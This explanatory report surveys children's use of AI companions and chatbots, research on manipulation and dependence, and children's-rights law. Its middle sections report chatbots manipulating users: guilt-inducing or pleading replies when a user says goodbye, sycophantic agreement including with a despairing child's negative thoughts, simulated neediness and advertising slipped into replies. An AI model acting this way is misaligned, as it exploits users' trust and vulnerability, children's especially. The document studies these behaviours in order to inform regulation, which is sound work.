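# Legal safeguards for children against manipulative AI chatbots and companion apps

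## What are AI companions, and how do children use them?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or marketed to sustain a personal relationship with its user, as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. The user types or speaks, and the system answers in character for as long as the user likes. Children use these products, and they also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for some of the same purposes. Lawmakers on several continents have begun writing rules for both, partly in response to the suicides of young people who had confided in a chatbot. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures in 2026, and 16 states that had passed such a law by the end of July.

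In this report, a provider is the company that develops a chatbot or offers it to users (American statutes usually call it the operator). A minor is a person under 18, unless the law under discussion sets another age.

### The products

Children encounter conversational AI in four kinds of product, including companion apps and general chatbots. On a companion app such as Character.AI, the user chooses or writes a character and talks to it, and the conversation is the whole product. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT handles open-ended tasks, from algebra to travel plans. It can also act as a companion, though its provider does not sell it as one.

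Other chatbots are built into services that children already use for something else. Snapchat's My AI appears in the app's chat list alongside the child's friends. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) describes research by the EU Kids Online network on children aged 9 to 16 in 20 European countries, who use generative AI in games and social media as well as for homework. Some toys also contain chatbots. Gabbo, a plush toy from the American company Curio, has a microphone and a speaker and uses an online language model to hold spoken conversations, so children who cannot yet read can use it.

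It is an open question whether the law should treat companion chatbots differently from general ones. JCOTS defines a companion chatbot by what its provider designs and markets it for, but finds the category "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" because the risks come from the underlying model and from design features that any chatbot can have. French survey data, discussed below, give some reason to keep the category, because users of companions are more likely than users of general chatbots to report spending more time on them than they want to. Each law defines the category differently, so the same app can be covered by one country's companion law but not by another's.

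All of these products use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that composes a reply by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. On its own, the model has no fixed personality and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the provider adds a persona and a memory. To create the persona, the provider writes instructions that the user normally never sees (a name, a backstory, a way of talking, perhaps an instruction to be affectionate), and the software includes them with every message sent to the model. Some providers also train the model further on sample dialogue in the voice they want. For memory, the software saves old messages or condenses them into notes, for instance that the user has a sister called Emma and dreads Mondays, and adds the relevant notes to the model's later input. A language model produces text only when another program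 calls it, so unprompted messages require a timer or a trigger, such as two days' absence. The software then requests an opening line from the model and sends it to the child's phone as a notification. A provider can usually switch off memory or notifications without disabling the rest of the product, so a law can target those features specifically.

### How many children use them

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025, 64% of the teenagers reported using chatbots (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). According to Pew figures given in Gallagher's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (2025), 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT, 23% use Google's Gemini and 20% use Meta AI. Among teenagers in lower- and middle-income households, 14% use Character.AI. Across all products,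 28% of teenagers use a chatbot at least daily.

Many children start using AI chatbots and companions well before they reach the official minimum age. Most services set that minimum at 13 and rely mainly on the age users declare at sign-up (Olunrewaju, *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*). In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds.

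The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media's comparable figure is 65%, but it covers only AI use in free time, and leaving out schoolwork may explain much of the gap. Olunrewaju cites a 2025 UK survey by the online safety charity Internet Matters, in which 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot.

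The most detailed European figures come from France. YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children that age between 24 and 30 June 2026 for interface, a Berlin think tank. The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026) reports that 56% of the youngest group, aged 11 and 12, use some form of generative AI every week. In this group, 40% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 33% use voice assistants, 23% use AI inside social media and 16% use AI companions.

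In the same survey, 59% of the young people who use AI companions said they spend more time on them than they would like, compared with 57% for AI inside social media and 45% for general-purpose tools (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). Of all the surveyed users of generative AI, 92% felt this way about at least one product. Galissaire, a researcher at interface, warns against reading the figures as evidence of addiction, since feeling that you spend too much time on a product is not a diagnosis.

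Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and that half did so regularly. The three-quarters figure is widely quoted, but a few months later Pew found that only 64% of the same age group used chatbots of any kind. Both figures are unlikely to be right if "companion" means a product like Character.AI. Many of Common Sense Media's respondents probably counted their conversations with general chatbots.

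### Companionship and confiding

Estimates of how many children use AI for company or to talk about their feelings range from one in twenty to nearly two in three. Differences in how the question is worded explain much of this range. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What kids and families think about AI across the EU*, asked about a list of purposes, and the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, has compared the young people's answers with those of parents. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* measures frequent use and compares three countries.

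Ipsos bva's *Les jeunes et l'IA* (2026) is larger, with 3,800 respondents in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, but they were aged 11 to 25, so its results also describe many adults. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned it. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports its main finding.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
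|---|---|---|---|
| Della Volpe and colleagues, as tabulated by the Lisbon Council | Young people in the EU, 2026 | Using AI for companionship | 5% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever getting emotional support or advice | 12% |
| YouGov for interface, in Galissaire | France, ages 11–12, users of generative AI only, June 2026 | Turning to AI to confide | 14% |
| Digital Wellness Lab | Teenagers in France, the US and Brazil | Frequently role-playing, expressing feelings or socialising | 10–15% in France, about a third in the US and Brazil |
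| Ipsos bva, in Insurance Journal | Four European countries, ages 11–25, January 2026 | Ever discussing intimate or personal matters | Nearly half |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | US students, ages 9–17, 2026 | Using AI for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

The JED question is broad. NPR interviewed a 17-year-old who, when "overwhelmed with a bunch of tasks," asks a chatbot to put them in order. She could truthfully answer yes to JED, though few people would call that companionship. Pew asked separately about emotional support, and its sample represents all American teenagers who live with their parents. Its 12% figure is therefore probably the best estimate of deliberate emotional use in the United States, although it is more than a year old. Pew also found that 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation.

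For most children, a chatbot seems to be more like a tool than a friend. Only 11% of the teenage users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey enjoy AI "a lot", and when respondents named the one platform they could not live without, 4% chose ChatGPT. Children who ask a chatbot about something usually talk to people too. At least half of the teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab's study had also taken the same topics to parents, friends or other adults. But a third of companion users in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person, and 24% had shared personal information such as their real name or location, as Digital Journal reported.

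That minority may include many of the children with the least support elsewhere. Internet Matters (2025) found that vulnerable children in the United Kingdom are more likely than their peers to use chatbots, and more likely to use them for companionship. In the French survey, half of the regular users of AI companions had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. JED likewise found that students who use AI when in distress more often reported poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. Neither survey can show whether the chatbot made these children feel worse or whether children who already felt bad sought one out.

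### What parents know

Parents underestimate how many children use AI. In France, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds use general-purpose AI tools weekly, but parents estimate that only 26% do. The gap is smaller among older children, at 62% against 52% for ages 13 to 15 and 70% against 61% for ages 16 and 17, according to The News International. In Pew's American survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots and 51% of parents thought their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Pew's comparison is more reliable because Pew surveyed teenagers and their own parents.

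Parents seem to overestimate how many children use AI for companionship. In the EU survey that the Lisbon Council tabulated, 20% of parents believed that their children used it this way, but only 5% of young people said they did. Parents also overestimated use for help with schoolwork (59% against 48%) and underestimated use for finding information (39% against 56%). Some teenagers may be too embarrassed to tell a pollster that they talk to a chatbot for company, so the parents' estimate of companionship use may be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

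These errors matter for legislation that gives parents the controls, as parts of the proposed EU KIDS Act would. Only 32% of the French parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% received no support. Galissaire therefore argues that the companies that design the systems should bear the main responsibility.

### The legal vocabulary

The rules in this field differ in whom they bind and how firmly. A treaty, such as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, binds the states that ratify it. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it. The Convention places duties on governments, so it affects companies that sell chatbots mainly through the national laws those governments pass. Recommendations, such as those the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers addresses to its member states, are not legally binding.

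An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement it. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so the details can vary from country to country. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which is central to European consumer law, is an example.

The EU KIDS Act of September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 are European Commission proposals and are not yet binding. To become law, each needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both institutions can amend the drafts, so the final wording may differ a good deal. A bill in Congress or a state legislature is likewise not binding until the legislature passes it and the president or governor signs it (or the legislature overrides a veto). Even a law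 in force may not yet have any practical effect, because legislators often set a later date from which particular duties apply.

The last distinction is between output rules and design rules. An output rule governs what a chatbot may say, such as a ban on encouraging self-harm. A design rule governs how the chatbot is built or how it behaves over time, such as a ban on pretending to be distressed when a child tries to leave. Olunrewaju describes the frameworks in Australia, the United Kingdom, California and New York as generally regulating categories of generated content, which makes them largely output rules. JCOTS advises Virginia to target design features instead.

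A technical argument supports that advice. A model's replies are probabilistic, and even its developers cannot know in advance how it will answer a given message. The provider can make prohibited replies less likely but cannot guarantee the compliance that an output rule demands. It does, however, choose whether to build features such as memory and notifications. Violations of output rules are easier to prove. A single saved reply can show that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, whereas an investigator who suspects that a product cultivates dependence may need weeks of conversation or the provider's internal documents to prove it.

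## How can a chatbot manipulate a child or create dependence?

Manipulation and emotional dependence are different problems, and a chatbot can cause one without the other. Manipulative design steers a user's choices by exploiting emotion, trust or inattention instead of informing the user. A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when relying on it for emotional support becomes hard to give up or displaces human relationships. A chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for saying goodbye may keep the child talking for another minute with no lasting effect, while another child may come to depend on a chatbot that never pressures anyone. Experiments show fairly convincingly that certain replies manipulate users. The evidence that chatbots cause lasting dependence is weaker, and most research on both problems involves adults.

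Companion apps earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when users stay longer and keep coming back (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). Most of the techniques described below make commercial sense for this reason.

### Simulated feelings

A companion chatbot can tell a child that it missed her, is proud of her or was hurt by her silence. It writes this way because the provider's hidden instructions are to play an affectionate character. The provider also sells this affection. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares".

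People, especially when they are lonely, readily attribute thoughts and feelings to things that respond to them. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites research in which children under 15 were particularly prone to it and sometimes described chatbots as friends similar to their human friends.

Their own experiment tested how much a chatbot's style matters. In 284 American families, a child aged 11 to 15 and a parent each read two conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot advises a student whose ideas for a group project were ignored by classmates. The conversations were similar in length and advice. In the "relational" version, the chatbot wrote that it cared, that it was proud of the student and that it would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, the chatbot was also supportive, but it pointed out that AI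 has no feelings and referred to what students in general experience.

Excluding those who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure, 67% of the children preferred the relational one, 14% preferred the transparent one and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53% chose the relational style and 29% the transparent one. On a five-point scale, the children rated the relational chatbot 3.62 for emotional closeness and the transparent one 2.83, a large effect (partial η² = 0.25). They also found the relational chatbot more human-like and slightly more trustworthy, but these effects were small (partial η² of about 0.02). Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Affectionate language made children feel closer to the chatbot without making its advice seem clearly more useful, so a provider could probably tone it down with little loss to the child.

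The children who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, by about 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. They were also more anxious, by about 6 points. These correlations suggest which children are most drawn to a chatbot that professes to care, but the children only read transcripts, and the study did not measure whether anyone came to rely on a chatbot. The transparent chatbot also referred to itself as "AI" in the third person, which may have sounded stiff and put some children off.

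A chatbot can comfort people without encouraging them to rely on it. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* compared two warm reply styles in an experiment, and both reduced negative feelings by more than 1.6 scale points. Participants who had received relational reassurance then expressed a stronger intention to rely on AI, while those whose chatbot had encouraged them to manage their own feelings recovered better in a later task without AI. The conversations had only three turns, so the result concerns intentions and immediate performance and provides little evidence about lasting dependence.

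A chatbot that pretends to need a child may do more harm than one that only pretends to be affectionate. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an analysis of Replika users' forum posts that identified the app's expressions of intense needs and demands as a possible cause of dependence. A child who believes a character suffers when left alone may feel responsible for it.

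### Flattery and agreement

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from how they are trained. After a model has learned to predict text, developers typically have it write several answers to the same message and ask people which they prefer. They use these judgements to train a second program that predicts how much people will like an answer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, so the process can reward agreement even when the user is wrong, without anyone at the company intending it. Flattery also pleases customers in the short term, as De Freitas and colleagues note, which gives a provider little commercial reason to remove it.

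Children have less experience by which to judge a chatbot's praise, and young adolescents are particularly sensitive to what others think of them. A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when the child is in despair. Kim and colleagues observe that, in several widely reported adolescent suicides, the chatbot's messages were intimate and highly affirming and sometimes agreed with the user's negative thoughts. Such cases cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot.

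Even young children may treat a chatbot as an authority on other people. At Uppsala University in Sweden, researchers let children aged six and eight choose whether to ask a parent in a nearby room or ChatGPT's voice mode each of 21 questions. When the question was about another person's behaviour or motives, the children chose ChatGPT more often, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). The experiment did not measure whether the children believed the answers or went on to use ChatGPT for company.

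Another, slower risk is that a chatbot that always agrees gives adolescents little practice in handling relationships. They learn this partly by dealing with friends who disagree, get bored and take offence. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) quotes a researcher, Ha, who calls such moments the "building blocks" of later relationships. The argument is reasonable given what psychologists know about adolescence, but researchers have not yet measured this effect in chatbot use.

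### Memory and constant availability

A companion app's notes about a child may include things she has told nobody else. When the app brings up last week's quarrel with her sister, it seems to have thought about her since. Between people, remembering a confidence is a sign of care, and a child has little reason to interpret it differently when an app does it. The stored notes also make it harder for her to leave, which helps the provider keep a subscriber. If she switches to another app, she has to start again with one that has no record of her.

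A companion app is also available at two in the morning and can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely, which no friend can do. This may really help a child who has nobody to talk to at night, but it also removes one of the usual reasons to seek out a person. The provider also gets more time to show advertisements or sell a subscription.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers' relationships with companion chatbots and sorts them into 53 topics. Posters describe companions as always available to hear their worries, and they link attachment to role-play and the chatbot's memory. Some also describe harm to users' well-being, social lives or schoolwork. But people who post about a problem are not typical users, and their posts cannot show that memory or availability caused it.

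Attachment can also make changes to a companion painful. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a provider updates their companion's personality. A law that makes a provider suddenly withdraw a companion from children could therefore distress the children who rely on it most.

### Pressure when the user tries to leave

The best evidence of manipulation concerns goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the most engaged users.

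The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. The users in this audit were simulated, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, produced none, so a companion app evidently doesn't need such replies. The audit does not show whether the other companies intended them. Several of these apps host many characters, some of them written by users. A model that imitates romantic fiction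 may produce clingy replies without any instruction to retain customers.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
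|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint, with the character grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative reply had a statistically significant effect. The hint increased messages by 1.31 standard deviations, which is very large, and the plea increased them by 0.43. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to fourteen times, sounds more dramatic than an extra minute and a half because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages.

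Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the more forceful replies made people angry, and they wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot.

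In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and judged the company behind it. Pleading and restraint made them more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it publicly. The hint did neither, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Customers may therefore punish a company for its crudest tactics but not for its most effective one, which is a fairly strong argument for regulating the hint.

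### Unprompted messages and advertising

An app can also start the conversation by sending a notification in the character's voice. To a child, this looks much like a message from a friend, which it would be rude to ignore. Companion apps have long sessions but lose many users over time, so a cheap message that brings some back is valuable to the provider. The politeness that De Freitas and colleagues observed suggests that such messages would work. However, they tested replies to people who were already talking, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for a child who has put the phone away.

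Advertising inside a chatbot's answers exploits the same trust. A provider can instruct the model to mention a product, or add an advertiser's text to its input, so that the recommendation comes from the chatbot the child confides in. A child can learn to recognise a banner as an advertisement, but will find it much harder to recognise one sentence in a conversation about feeling ugly before a school party. An app with a memory could also choose the product to suit the child's worry. Providers have a direct incentive to do this because advertisers pay them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time of the audit, which did not examine whether any of it appeared in the companions' replies.

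### Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

Surveys like those of young users' moods cannot separate cause from effect, but a trial that assigns people at random can.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The trial compared text with a neutral and an engaging voice, and personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures, but this doesn't show that heavier use caused harm, because people who were already struggling may have used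 it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include a group without AI. It assigned people either to chat with Replika every day or to play word games. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek one out because they are unhappy.

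The clearest experimental evidence of social harm comes from ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Of these users, 84% used AI mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10), and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact even if it does not simulate affection, and a law that covers only companion chatbots would not address this.

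Evidence from longer studies is less certain. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The standardised indirect associations with well-being were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03. The follow-up survey measured current chatbot use and time with other people at the same point, so it is unclear which affected the other.

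*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

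What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults after a year and found that using AI to manage feelings explained more of the problematic use than frequency did. Part of this link may come from the questionnaire, because the scale for problematic use includes questions about turning to AI for relief from helplessness or anxiety. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them but that the research does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

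### Evidence of benefit

AI companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the chatbot. In a Korean study, students who used a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks became 15% less lonely and 18% less socially anxious, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, though some of that change might also have happened without the chatbot.

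Products built for well-being may do better than products built to retain users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of Flourish, reports improvements in mental health and well-being. When asked what the app had been like, 58% of participants mentioned better overall well-being without being prompted to. Flourish also produced no manipulative farewells in the audit. Across a wider range of products, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) finds some potential to reduce depression and distress, but describes the evidence on emotional support as underdeveloped and many of the studies as short.

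In a survey of 1,009 American adolescents and young adults, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those had found it somewhat or very helpful (Center for Deployment Psychology, *By the Numbers*, 2026). Those ratings don't measure whether the users got better, and flattering advice may feel particularly helpful. The practice seems rarer in England, where *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used chatbots this way. Nearly all of these users also had help from friends, family or professionals. About two-thirds still wanted more support, which taking the chatbot away would not by itself provide.

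### How far do the adult findings apply to children?

The results of the farewell experiments probably apply to children fairly well, even though the average participant was over 40. Children can also be curious and polite, and the most effective reply worked after only five minutes of conversation. Pleading may work better on children than on adults, many of whom found it absurd or irritating, because a child is more likely to believe that the character really will be lonely.

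The results on loneliness are harder to apply to children. They see classmates every school day whether or not they use a chatbot, which may protect them from the isolation that some adults experience. But they are still learning how to make and keep friends, so spending an hour with a chatbot instead of other people could harm them more than it would harm an adult.

Younger people are not always more susceptible. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants became slightly more emotionally dependent than younger ones, though this is not evidence about 12-year-olds. Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) trusted chatbots but tended to avoid emotional conversations with them, and one objected that even the phrase "tries its best" made a chatbot sound too human. Age differences within childhood may also matter. In *How Children Design and Reason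 about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children designed their own chatbots. Those aged 8 to 13 emphasised social and emotional qualities, while those aged 14 to 18 put more weight on a chatbot's openness about its limits. The two groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Research on dependence among adolescents has so far found mostly modest associations. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* links dependence to narcissistic traits and, more weakly, to anxiety, but cannot show that either causes it. Few studies follow minors over time. The nearest equivalent, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, followed students over three waves, but many of them were probably adults. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more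 social anxiety, though in one analysis greater perceived support also predicted slightly less loneliness.

A randomised trial with teenagers could provide stronger evidence than another survey. Assigning children to use a companion for months would be hard to justify ethically, but Zhao and colleagues used a design that only requires some participants to stop using AI for two weeks.

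## What do human rights instruments require?

Human rights treaties bind governments. The main one on children, the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), obliges almost every government in the world to protect children from exploitation and to respect their privacy and their freedom to look for information. It does not mention AI, but UN and European bodies have since explained how these duties apply to digital products, and from 2025 some of them have addressed chatbots that imitate friendship. These newer texts are more specific, but most are only recommendations. A provider that builds a manipulative companion app therefore seldom breaks international law itself, though a government that allows the app may be in breach.

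### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

All countries but one have ratified the Convention, according to UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026). The exception is the United States, where many of the largest chatbot providers have their headquarters.

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. A government may weigh other interests, but it cannot treat the child's as just one consideration among many. The article applies to legislatures, courts, administrative authorities and welfare institutions, but not to an ordinary app company.

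Under Article 5, states must respect the guidance that parents give their children, provided it fits the child's "evolving capacities". Parents should have less control as the child matures. A law that let parents read every message their child sends to a chatbot, whether the child is 7 or 17, would be hard to reconcile with Article 5.

Article 13 protects a child's freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state may restrict it only by law and where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The child's own welfare is not on that list, so a government restricting chatbots to protect the child would probably have to rely on public health or on the Convention's other articles. Under Article 17, children also have a right of access to material from diverse sources, especially material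 that promotes well-being and health, and states should encourage guidelines against harmful material. Article 16 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a child's privacy or correspondence, which is relevant to both the notes a companion app stores and parental monitoring.

Three articles of the Convention deal with harm and exploitation. Article 19 covers physical and mental violence, abuse and neglect of children in the care of parents, guardians or another person, but a chatbot does not fit that description of a carer well. Article 32 protects children from economic exploitation, though most of it is about child labour. Article 36 fits best because it covers "all other forms of exploitation prejudicial to any aspects of the child's welfare". An app that makes a child feel guilty for leaving, in order to sell more subscriptions, could plausibly fall under it. However, the Convention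 does not define exploitation and has no specific rule on manipulation.

### General Comment No. 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of independent experts, monitors how states apply the Convention and publishes its interpretations as general comments. Its *General comment No. 25* (2021) covers the digital environment, including AI, and draws on consultations with 709 children in 28 countries. General comments are not binding in themselves, but they carry weight. In 2010 the International Court of Justice wrote that it should give "great weight" to the interpretations of a similar body, the UN Human Rights Committee.

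Paragraph 62 comes closest to a rule against manipulation. In it, the Committee encourages states to use data protection law and rules on product design to define and ban practices that "manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought and belief. One example it gives is emotional analytics, which is software that infers how a person feels. The Committee also asks states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Taken literally, that would outlaw an automated reading tutor that praises a child for finishing a page. The Committee presumably meant influence that bypasses the child's own judgement, but it gives no test for identifying such influence.

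Under paragraph 61, filtering, profiling, marketing and automated decisions should not "supplant, manipulate or interfere with" children's ability to form and express opinions. It targets companies and political actors that promote a particular worldview. The paragraph applies poorly to sycophancy, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever a despairing child writes is not promoting a view of its own.

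The Committee is strictest on profiling. Under paragraph 42, states should make it illegal to profile or target children of any age for commercial purposes, whether the company uses information they gave or characteristics it inferred. States should also ban the use of emotional analytics to promote products to children. The paragraph makes no exception for consent. These bans would cover an app that notes that a girl feels ugly before a school party and then recommends make-up to her. It is less clear whether they also cover an app that uses what it remembers about her only to keep her subscribed. Paragraph 41 calls for a clear distinction between product placement and other content, which would apply to an advertisement inside a chatbot's reply.

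Several paragraphs concern design:

- Paragraph 15 warns that digital devices should not become "a substitute for in-person interactions among children" or between children and their parents. It accepts that precautions may be necessary in the early years, which is relevant to AI toys.
- Paragraph 40 criticises automated notifications that can interrupt sleep.
- Paragraph 96 suggests regulating against "digital design that undermines children's development and rights".
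- Paragraph 110 names "highly persuasive or gambling-like design features" and asks states to stop businesses targeting children with techniques "designed to prioritize commercial interests over those of the child".

A breach of a rule modelled on paragraph 110 could be hard to prove, because the wording refers to what the technique is designed to do, and even De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells could not establish intent. A law based on the effect of the design instead of its purpose would avoid this problem.

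The Committee published the comment in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Its examples come mostly from advertising, games and automated filtering, and it does not discuss products that express love for a child.

### The Council of Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. People can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights for violating the Convention, and a state can violate it by failing to protect a child from someone else. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), an unknown person had posted a dating advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the service provider identify the person. The court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. There is no comparable judgment on a chatbot yet,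 but the reasoning could apply to a state that left a serious and well-documented danger unregulated.

In its 2018 recommendation on children's rights in the digital environment, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks member states to prohibit the profiling of children by law. The law may allow exceptions for the child's best interests or an overriding public interest if it contains safeguards. This prohibition covers more purposes than paragraph 42 of the UN comment, which concerns commercial profiling, but it also allows more exceptions. The Committee also asks states to protect children from unfair commercial practices and to apply data protection principles to connected toys.

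The Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers* (2019), issued a year later, addresses the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. It is mainly concerned with targeted messages, including political ones, that exploit personal data, and it warns that personalised persuasion could weaken people's "cognitive autonomy", their ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. It mentions children only briefly, among the groups that may be especially unaware of how companies exploit data.

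Its most useful contribution is to describe unacceptable manipulation as influence that may be subliminal, may exploit "existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases", or may encroach on "the independence and authenticity of individual decision-making". This description fits a companion that pleads with a lonely child to stay, because the companion is exploiting a vulnerability. A companion's hint that it has one more thing to say, which was the most effective reply in the farewell experiments, is harder to classify. It works through curiosity, as many chapter endings in children's novels do. The ministers did not settle where the line between persuasion and manipulation lies, but they encouraged states to hold public debates about it and to take proportionate measures against manipulation.

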